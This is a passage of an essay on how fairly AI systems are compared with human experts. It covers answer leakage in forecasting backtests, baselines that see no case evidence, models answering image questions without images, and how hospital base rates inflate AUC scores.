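| Residents and fellows (doctors in training) | 65.5% |
| Specialists, on 166 cases in their own field | 66.3% |
| Two people pooled | 75% |
| Five people pooled | 80% |
| Nine people pooled | 85.6% |

A program that scored 70% on these cases would do better than the average specialist but worse than the average pair. A model looks better when compared with novices or individuals than with experts or teams. In these data, going from one person to two raised accuracy more than going from student to specialist. Accuracy also depended on the scoring rule. Groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time when only their first diagnosis counted and 89.6% when their first five did.

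The right comparison depends on who would otherwise do the job. For a village clinic with one doctor, the relevant comparison is with one doctor. Nori and colleagues ask whether it is fairer to compare a system like theirs with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. The physicians in their study were all generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The system's most accurate setting ran several simulated panels of doctors and combined the results, so comparing it with individual physicians favors the system.

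When a model is compared with the best of several experts, part of that expert's score is luck, as it was for the best clinician in Meehl's comparisons. The 21 physicians took about 36 cases each, and the best got 41% right. If all 21 had been equally good, with a true accuracy of 20%, the highest score would still have been about 33% on average. An evaluator can remove this luck by picking the best expert on one half of the cases and scoring that person on the other half. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses the best of at least two human attempts on each task as its baseline. This favors the humans because the best attempts may come from different people, so no single expert has to do that well on every task.

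In forecasting, "the median human" can mean the forecaster with the median score or the median of people's forecasts for each event. Suppose three forecasters consider three events, all of which happen. The first gives them probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, the second 30%, 90% and 60%, and the third 60%, 30% and 90%. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), so the median forecaster's score is 0.22. But the median forecast for every event is 60%, which scores 0.16 because it pools three people's opinions. A model that scored 0.19 would therefore beat the median forecaster but lose to the median forecast.

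### Time, pay, tools and information

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how testing conditions change a human baseline. They gave 153 people questions about pictures from ten existing tests of AI vision. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question were right 66.9% of the time. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people in the first condition and 6 beat those in the second.

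Even unlimited time didn't make the comparison entirely fair. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, Kang and colleagues measured human accuracy of 60.6% at best, against a published figure of 98.95%. The two figures come from different question samples and answer formats, but people in the new study also saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. Some details may have been too small to see, and on such a test a human score without zoom depends mostly on the display.

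Low pay and haste also make the model look better by comparison, because people who are rushed or have no reason to try hard make careless mistakes. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked their physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. By contrast, *TasteVal* hired 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading and writing a short literature review before starting.

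Equal tools are harder to define. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend giving people and systems the same instructions, examples, response format and external tools. But a language model has trained on many textbooks and can, in effect, still consult them when reference materials are banned. Doctors in the Microsoft study could not use search engines because the cases were published online and a search might have found the answers. The restriction had a good reason, but it removed a tool doctors use at work, so the result shows how they perform from memory. To measure how doctors perform in practice, an evaluator can give them an offline library that excludes the test cases.

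A model trained on thousands of items from the same source as the test also has a less visible information advantage over a person seeing the test for the first time. The model has learned how often each answer is correct, while the person has to guess. Any resulting lead comes from the base rate. Telling people the base rate and letting them practice on a few dozen cases with the answers removes much of this advantage. Doctors have the advantage instead when they have examined a patient and the model has only the file.

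### The same cases in the same period

Models and humans should answer the same questions, because otherwise the side with the easier cases has an advantage. Studies often don't meet this standard. The main chart from Nori and colleagues compares AI results on all 304 cases with physicians' results on 56 of them. The mismatch probably didn't create the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on the 56 cases than on the full set.

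When comparing forecasts by people and models, the date matters as much as the question. A model that answers a month after the people did has an extra month of news, which usually makes the event easier to predict. Reusing old human scores creates a related problem, as in ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting test whose human baseline is ageing. If this year's questions are easier than the ones people answered, a new model may appear to have overtaken them even if it is no better at forecasting.

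Similar mismatches undermined earlier claims of superhuman performance. Around 2020, language models began to outscore people on standard tests of language understanding. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tasks, they eventually led on six. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, checked where the human scores came from. On almost all the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. A sample that small has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the best system's lead of 3.4 points.

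The methods also differed from task to task. Some human scores were majority votes of five people, while another was an average of individual scores. Participants earned $3.60 an hour on one task and $23.75 on six others. Those in a task about word meanings were not lexicographers and had no dictionary definitions to work from. Some of the official answers were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key gives "true" for the question of whether washing your hair with it is bad. A system can match such an error by picking up patterns in the training data, whereas a careful reader will be marked wrong. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either way on whether these systems were superhuman.

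A broader review suggests that such weaknesses persisted. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined 113 human baselines from tests of foundation models. They also wrote a checklist for judging baselines, based on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods lack the rigor and documentation needed to compare people with models reliably.

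In the audit by Kang and colleagues, 52 of 101 reports that introduced tests of AI vision had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people who produced it. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that missing documentation prevents anyone from finding out whether a study was careless, but does not prove that it was. Reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) now call for these details.

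### When people's answers are the answer key

Many tests have no independent record of the truth, so researchers use the majority opinion of human labelers as the answer key. A model with better judgment than the labelers can then score lower than one that imitates them. Suppose the majority label is right in 90% of cases. A perfect model will disagree with it in the other 10% and score 90%, while a model that copies the majority label every time, mistakes included, will score 100%.

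Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out how to compare a model with people even when nobody knows the true answers. Their method puts a ceiling on human accuracy and a floor under the model's. The ceiling comes from how often the labelers agree with one another. If two people are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of cases, so they must agree at least that often. Working backwards gives

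average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between labelers)

This holds as long as one labeler being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The floor is how often the model agrees with the pooled human label. If the floor is above the ceiling, the model is more accurate than the average labeler, subject to sampling error.

They applied the method to SNLI, a test in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They estimated that human accuracy was at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by a more cautious calculation. One model agreed with the pooled label 91.9% of the time. From this and the 87.9% figure, they were more than 99.9% confident that the model was better than the average labeler. For a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, their confidence was at most 62%.

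The floor is the weak point because it assumes that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. A model trained on human labels may well repeat the mistake more often. If 90% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are right, and a model reproduces 95% of both the right and the wrong labels, its true accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. The method would certify it as at least 95% accurate. Xu, Walder and Xu checked the assumption on two tasks with known answers, counting colors and counting shapes. The models for those tasks had trained on computer-generated images, so they had little opportunity to learn human mistakes. Xu, Walder and Xu advise collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumption for each new task. Even when it holds, the certificate compares the model with the average labeler, who may be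 an untrained online worker.

When the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with a biopsy or an election, it is a better standard for scoring answers than any panel's judgment. The risk is that the model already has access to it.

### Unresolved questions and private cases

Leakage almost always favors the model, and the surest way to prevent it is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Researchers may then have to wait months or years for the outcomes, so most such tests stick to short-range questions. The model can also still copy human forecasts that are already public. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the market's odds and measuring how far it improves on them.

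Luck also has a large effect on live test results, because events in the same period tend to depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin that decides whether a series of later flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster who doesn't know which will say 50% for every flip. A gambler who says 67% every time will beat the honest forecaster in half of all contests and lose badly in the other half. A presidential election can similarly affect the answers to hundreds of questions about the following year. When many models compete, the winner may be one that guessed the election result correctly, so evaluators should repeat the test over several separate periods.

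In medicine, evaluators can use private case files or very recent ones. Nori and colleagues hid their 56 newest cases from their developers until the method was final, and most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, which is evidence against memorization. But hiding cases from developers does not keep them out of a model's training data. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have trained on the older cases, even though those were behind a paywall.

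A private case can also be too similar to a public one. Declerck and colleagues cite an experiment in which BART, a question-answering model, got 76% on test questions it had seen in training but less than 2% on those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. They add that researchers can overfit even a hidden test, because methods that happen to do well on it spread faster.

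### Cutoff dates and search filters

Backtests are quicker. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) states the basic rule that the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, must be no later than the forecast date, and the forecast must come before the outcome. Developers publish cutoff dates, but mainly to tell users when a model's information may be out of date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that reliable knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, nearly a year before the company's stated cutoff. The model gave September 2021 as its cutoff.

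That discrepancy is fairly harmless, but errors in the other direction can mean that the training data contains answers to the test questions. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked for the date Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, it could not identify a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. Fewer such events are available as developers train on more recent text and release models faster.

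Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore what they know when told to, using nine models and about 470 questions. The models did much better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48% of that advantage. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned a later event, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

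Earlier questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on events from the last three months of 2024. The events came after GPT-5.1's training cutoff, and it had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, did better, at 0.136. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. An evaluator can run the same comparison on any pair of models with different cutoffs.

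A question's presence in a backtest can also give away its answer, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. A backtest avoids it by including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Models that search the web need a further safeguard against finding the answer, and search engines' date filters are a poor one. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* found that sites update old pages without changing the date and that sidebars show newer stories. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles, for example, had a sidebar reporting a launch in December 2023. Pages can also reveal that something didn't happen. One question asked whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024,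 and the search returned a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. On 93 questions where Google had returned a page that revealed the answer, the researchers' model had almost the same Brier score without search results (0.244) as with leak-free ones (0.242), so nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks.

Even after the offending pages are deleted, today's search engine can leak later information through how it ranks old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently, a year before the pandemic made it famous. A fixed archive of old pages with a simple word-matching search avoids this problem but finds less.

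The more careful backtests combine several defenses. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters search results by date, has a language model check each one for leaks, limits its other data tools to the same date and blocks the web pages where the questions are resolved. Ma and colleagues combined a cutoff rule with a date filter and a leak detector, and an audit found leaks in only 1.37% of the results that got through. But their models could see up to 20 search results per question. If each result had an independent 1.37% chance of leaking, about 24% of full sets of 20 would contain at least one leak.

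## Scoring baselines that see no case evidence

Even when no answers leak, a model can outscore experts by relying on base rates or quirks of the test. An evaluator can measure how high a score this produces by running baselines that lack the case evidence on the same test. These no-evidence baselines range from a single fixed answer to a model trained on thousands of old questions.

| Baseline | What it uses | What follows if it matches the experts |
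|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | The most common answer | Reaching the experts' score takes no judgment at all |
| Base rate of the reference class | How often the outcome occurs in similar cases | Reaching it takes only knowledge of the group |
| Actuarial formula | A few recorded facts about each case | The rest of the file gives the experts no measurable advantage |
| The tested model with the evidence removed | The question and whatever the model learned in training | This model can reach the experts' score without the evidence |
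| A trained guesser | The question and patterns in thousands of earlier questions and answers | A model can learn to pass the test without ever seeing the evidence |

If a baseline that sees no case evidence matches the experts' score, the score cannot show whether a model reads the evidence well. The experts may still have used the evidence, as the scan readers did when they lost to a program that always answered "no".

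### Always guessing "reverse"

The US Supreme Court usually either affirms or reverses a lower court's decision. In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) built a program that predicts the outcome from facts such as the legal issue, the lower court and the justices' voting records. Using only information available before each decision, the program correctly predicted the outcomes of 70.2% of cases from 1816 to 2015.

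That is 20 points better than a coin flip, but the common wisdom among lawyers is to always guess "reverse", which was right in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms in the data. Over the full two centuries, that rule would have been right in only 40% of cases (11,291 of 28,009).

Katz and colleagues therefore tried two more baselines. The first predicts whichever outcome has been more common over the Court's entire history up to that term. Affirmances were so common in earlier periods that this rule still predicts "affirm" today, and it has done poorly for 50 years. The second uses only the previous ten terms. It was right 67.5% of the time over the whole period, which cuts the program's lead from 20 points to less than 3. Under Chief Justice Roberts, the program's accuracy fell relative to both this rule and "always reverse".

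### Which group the base rate comes from

All three baselines use a base rate for Supreme Court decisions, but they take it from different reference classes. Suppose a commentator is right about 60% of the cases from those last 35 terms. A baseline that always guesses "affirm", as the full history suggests, is right about 37% of them, 23 percentage points below the commentator. A baseline that always guesses "reverse" is right about 63%, 3 points above the commentator. An evaluator could make the commentator look good by choosing the first comparison, without stating anything false.

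As classes get narrower, they soon contain too few cases for an evaluator to get a useful rate. The Court decides 70 to 90 cases a term, so ten terms supply about 800. Katz and colleagues sorted the courts that cases come from into 16 categories, which leaves about 50 cases in each on average. Their data also distinguish up to 384 legal issues, which leaves about two cases per issue.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by naming several plausible classes before seeing the answers, computing each class's rate from past cases only, and comparing the model with the best-performing baseline. Katz and colleagues chose their ten-term window after checking which length worked well on the same cases. That hindsight improved the baseline, which made it harder for their own program to beat. In forecasting tests where the model receives a prediction market's price, the price itself is another baseline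 to include.

### Two facts about a defendant

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, it has assessed more than a million people since 1998. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with a linear formula that uses only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The formula was almost exactly as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 features.

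The other 135 features therefore gave COMPAS no measurable advantage on those defendants. They may contain no further information that predicts crime, or COMPAS may use them badly. Either way, its accuracy does not prove that its scores reflect a detailed analysis of a defendant's circumstances.

Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of defendants. They had little or no expertise in criminal justice, but they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. When Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, people and algorithms again did about equally well under similar conditions. On three other datasets, the algorithms did better. Similar accuracy on one set of cases is therefore weak evidence that people and a program would be similarly accurate on another.

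### Answering without the question

Language researchers have used no-evidence baselines for years. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) studied ten datasets of sentence pairs like those in SNLI, where the task is to judge whether the first sentence supports the second. A model trained to answer from the second sentence alone should have done no better than always giving the most common answer, but it did much better on several of the datasets.

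Modern language models can do something similar without special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer choices from three multiple-choice tests but not the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. The largest gain was 33 points, when Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

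The models might also have memorized the tests. To check, the researchers supplied the questions but made all four choices blank or identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models did little or no better than the baseline. The researchers then asked the models to guess the missing question from the choices and answer it. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 answered correctly after guessing a question that one of the choices could answer. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

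Newer models can do this too. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on a test of grade-school science when it saw only the choices. In one item, the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, although the hidden question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

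Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that answering correctly from the options alone is not always a flaw, because the models often recalled relevant facts or worked out the missing question, both of which take skill. This is a fair defense of the models' intelligence, but a correct answer reached this way doesn't show any skill at examining case evidence.

### Answering without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked AI models about images without attaching any. The models often described the missing image as if they could see it, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. When asked how many people were in a crowd photograph, for example, Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight. On 200 such questions, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured similar rates, from 57.3% to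 75.0%, in 14 models that answered without relevant visual evidence.

A mirage can contain the correct answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and versions 2.5 and 3 of Gemini Pro) six widely used tests of visual understanding, three of them medical. Each model took every test with the images and again without them, using the same instructions. The researchers then calculated:

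mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests toward the top. One of the six tests, MMMU-Pro, covers college subjects, and its designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Three of the models still got between 45% and 50% of its four-choice questions right without the images.

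The mirage score overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. One of the medical tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. If a model scored 70% on it with images, random guessing without them would give a mirage score of 50 / 70, or 71%. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing, which is a simple version of a skill score. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five choices per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing leaves 23.8 and 41.5 points, so the model kept 57% of its advantage over chance without images.

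Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and test, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images provided. That requires a mirage score above 50%. The pattern is strong but has exceptions, since counts elsewhere in the paper imply scores of only 47% for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge.

### Why the prompt matters

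Evaluators who want a model's score without images often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving the image out without mentioning it. They gave GPT-5.1 three tests both ways, and it scored lower on all three when told to guess. In 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored higher when the missing image wasn't mentioned. It scored lower in 5 and the same in 2.

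A guessing prompt can therefore make a model seem to depend on images more than it does. Suppose a model scores 75% with images, 55% without them if it isn't told they are missing, and 45% without them if it is told to guess. The images seem to add 20 points over the first baseline and 30 over the second.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told the image is missing answers cautiously, using only obvious clues, while a model that responds as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the test. They acknowledge that they did not test this explanation directly, and they ran the comparison on only one model. The guessing prompt also asked the model to give reasons, which might have affected the score. But just naming the test in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two medical tests, which fits the idea that models learn patterns specific to particular tests.

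A model's score without case evidence is best treated as a lower limit on how well it can do without that evidence. An evaluator can try several prompts, including one that doesn't mention the missing evidence, and use the highest score as the baseline.

This approach fails if the model refuses to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to decline when an image was blank or didn't match the question. The rate of mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, although the models also declined some questions with valid images. Such training makes models safer for patients whose scans fail to upload. But a model that declines every question without an image scores zero, and it may still rely on the question's wording when an image is attached. The evaluator therefore needs to test a different model to measure how well the questions can be answered from their wording alone.

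### A guesser that beat radiologists

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the images. On a sample of 200 cases, Google's MedGemma scored 83.84% and the best of three radiology residents scored 77.27%. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert human performance in reading chest X-rays.

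Asadi and colleagues then trained a "super-guesser" for the same test. They started with a version of Qwen2.5, a language model that can't process images and has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. They trained it on 100,000 of the test's public practice questions and answers, without the X-rays. On questions held out from training, it beat every leading model they compared it with, although those models could see the X-rays, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The original Qwen model came out about nine months before the test, so it is unlikely to have learned the answers before this training.

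The human comparison is weak because it included only three radiologists, all still in training, and they had not studied 100,000 earlier questions as the guesser had. Part of the guesser's lead therefore comes from familiarity with the test. But the guesser never saw an X-ray, so a system can beat these doctors on this test without being able to read one. MedGemma may read X-rays well, but its score on this test is poor evidence that it does.

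The result also doesn't show whether the guesser learned population base rates, such as which findings are common in chest X-rays, or quirks of the test, such as how GPT-4o tends to phrase correct answers.

An evaluator can learn more by also testing the experts without the images. Suppose the residents' accuracy fell from 70% to 45% without the X-rays, while a model's fell from 84% to 80%. The X-rays would then add 25 points to the residents' accuracy and only 4 to the model's, even though the model scored higher.

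### Filtering out the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing tests. The evaluator runs every model under comparison without images and removes any question that at least one of them gets right. The evaluator can also train a text-only guesser and remove the questions it gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images.

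The researchers applied B-Clean to three tests, without the optional step. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each.

| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

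Accuracies are with images, before and after filtering.

Lucky guesses account for much of B-Clean's removal of three quarters of a test, so that figure doesn't prove that most of the questions were bad. If three models guess at random and independently on a question with five choices, at least one will be right with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a test even if none of its questions were flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, flags a question only when at least two of three models can answer it from the choices alone. With random guessing, that rule would flag about 10% of five-choice questions.

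Filtering also keeps the questions that models guess wrong without the evidence, so a model that makes the same guesses will score below chance. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, where chance is about 20%. A low score on the filtered test therefore doesn't measure how little a model can see.

Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores can only be used to compare the models used in the filtering. Even those comparisons are uncertain. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three tests, but their final scores differed by only about 5 questions on one and 10 on the other. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, warn more generally that conclusions drawn about a question from models' answers depend on which models are tested. If they are all bad at reading charts, for example, we can learn little from their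 failures about what evidence a chart question requires.

### Splitting a medical score into its parts

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each part of a question contributes to accuracy. It used 7,706 multiple-choice questions with images from six medical collections, including published case challenges from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The accuracies below are averages over 13 setups of openly available models.

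| What the models saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 22.1% |
| Answer options only | 29.7% |
| Options and image | 43.8% |
| Options and question text | 54.0% |
| Options, question text and image | 62.6% |

Without the image, the models kept 79% of their advantage over random guessing. The image adds 8.7 points for a model that already has the question text, but 14.1 points for one that has only the options. The figures differ because the text and image share some information. For instance, an X-ray that shows pneumonia adds less if the text already mentions the patient's fever and cough. An evaluator should report both figures, because neither alone measures the image's contribution.

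The question text in these tests often includes the patient's history and symptoms, which are case evidence. A model that diagnoses from them is doing part of a doctor's job. The 54.0% is therefore a no-evidence baseline only for the claim that a model reads medical images. To get one for the broader claim that it diagnoses patients, the evaluator would also have to remove the history and symptoms.

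Wang and colleagues also trained two guessers and tested them on 3,743 questions. The first was given only the answer options and facts about them, such as their length and which collection they came from. It scored 38.1%, well above the 29.7% that ordinary models scored when given only the options. It did best on a collection called MedThinkVQA, where it scored 57.8% and chance was 20%. The correct option was longer than all the others in 38.5% of that collection's questions. The second guesser, which was also given the question text, scored 53.8% overall.

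The researchers then used filtering and editing to build a new test of 1,000 harder questions, also called MedQA-MM. Models scored 5.2% with only the text and options, which is far below chance, as expected after filtering. They scored 28.5% with only the image and options, and 26.6% with all three. The researchers classified 70 wrong answers on the new test and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the questions or data. Strict filtering can collect questions with faulty answer keys, because these are among the questions models consistently get wrong.

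### What a successful guesser leaves open

A trained guesser can show that a test is passable without the evidence, but not that the tested model passed it that way. Suppose a model with images gets 80 of 100 questions right and a guesser without images gets 70. The model could have earned its score by guessing the same 70 and using the images for only 10, or by reading all 80 answers from the images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model with an image used it. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

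Some models use the evidence even when they could answer correctly without it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), researchers took sentence pairs that a model could classify from one sentence alone and edited the other sentence so that the correct answer changed. Models trained on complete pairs could follow the change, despite strong clues pointing to the old answer. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that such models may still rely on these clues, depending on the task and data.

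Wang and colleagues tested for this reliance with 306 medical questions whose correct option was noticeably longer than the rest. They lengthened one or two wrong options without changing the image or the correct option. Average accuracy with the image fell by 6.6 points, and models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often. The models had been relying on length even when they had the image, but length accounted for only a small part of their accuracy. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.4, lost 1.8 points, which could be chance. Swapping or hiding parts of the image tests more directly whether a model uses it.

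A test can be flawed even if a baseline that sees no evidence fails it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an SNLI item in which the first sentence says a boy is smiling at a camera and the second says he is crying. A model that saw only the second sentence got the answer wrong. A model that also saw the word "camera", but not "smiling", correctly answered that the sentences contradict each other, because similar training examples that paired cameras with crying children were contradictions. A baseline that sees no evidence can't detect this pattern, because the pattern depends on a word from the evidence.

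## Choosing cases so that group knowledge does not decide the result

No-evidence baselines measure how much group knowledge helps on an existing test. An evaluator who chooses the cases can instead build a test where group knowledge helps little or not at all.

### Two wards

Suppose a test covers 1,000 hospital patients, 500 from each of two wards. In the first ward, 200 patients (40%) have pneumonia, and in the second, 10 do (2%). One judge never looks at a scan and rates every patient in the first ward as more likely to have pneumonia than any patient in the second.

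Researchers often score such ratings by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 210 ill patients and 790 healthy ones, there are 165,900 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient to compare.

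| Ill patient's ward | Healthy patient's ward | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 200 × 490 = 98,000 | 1 |
| First | First | 200 × 300 = 60,000 | ½ |
| Second | Second | 10 × 490 = 4,900 | ½ |
| Second | First | 10 × 300 = 3,000 | 0 |

The judge earns 98,000 + 30,000 + 2,450 = 130,450 points, for an AUC of 0.79. Within either ward every pair is a tie, so his AUC there is 0.50. Suppose a radiologist doesn't know the wards but rates ill patients above healthy ones 75% of the time, whichever wards they come from. Her AUC is 0.75, which is lower than the judge's even though he has never seen a scan.

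Differences in base rates between groups affect the AUC, even though it stays the same when the overall share of ill patients changes. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this effect in real X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The researchers calculated this baseline only after an outside review of their analysis.

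A neural network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from both. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. Networks trained on only one hospital's X-rays scored about the same on new X-rays from that hospital, 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. So the network trained on both did not reach 0.931 by reading either hospital's X-rays better. Another network could identify an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time, so the first network could have used the hospital in its predictions.

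### Three ways to choose the cases

The evaluator could choose equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, match patients within wards, or test the judges again at different base rates. These are the AUCs that the two judges would get on average:

| Test | Judge who knows only the ward | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Equal numbers of ill and healthy patients | 0.79 | 0.75 |
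| Each ill patient matched with a healthy one from the same ward | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The two wards' base rates swapped | 0.21 | 0.75 |

To balance the test, the evaluator keeps all 210 ill patients, picks 210 healthy ones at random, and discards the other 580. Always answering "no" is then right 50% of the time instead of 79%. Balancing also catches a model that always answers "yes", which would get full marks on some sets of chest X-ray questions. But the ward still helps predict the answer. About 130 of the 210 healthy patients will come from the second ward, so a judge who answers "yes" for the first ward and "no" for the second will be right about 330 of the 420 patients, or 79%.

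Matching uses the same number of patients but takes each healthy one from the same ward as an ill one, which makes the ward useless as a clue. Matching works only for groups the evaluator knows about and has recorded. Zech and colleagues found that networks could also recognize the department within a hospital, and departments can differ greatly in how many of their patients are ill. Each additional variable makes matches harder to find. Matching can also remove some of the case evidence that a good judge should use, for example if the evaluator matches patients on breathing rate, which pneumonia raises.

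An evaluator who has too few patients to discard any can keep them all and calculate the AUC separately for each ward. But the second ward has only ten ill patients, so its AUC would be very imprecise.

Changing the base rates can expose a judge who relies on them. If the evaluator finds enough patients to swap the two wards' rates, a judge who still ranks the first ward higher will be wrong far more often than right, while the radiologist's score won't change. Zech and colleagues similarly varied two hospitals' base rates in their training data. They made several sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the trained network did about as well on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, as on new X-rays from the original two. When the rates were 9% and 1%, the network did better on new X-rays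 from the original two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

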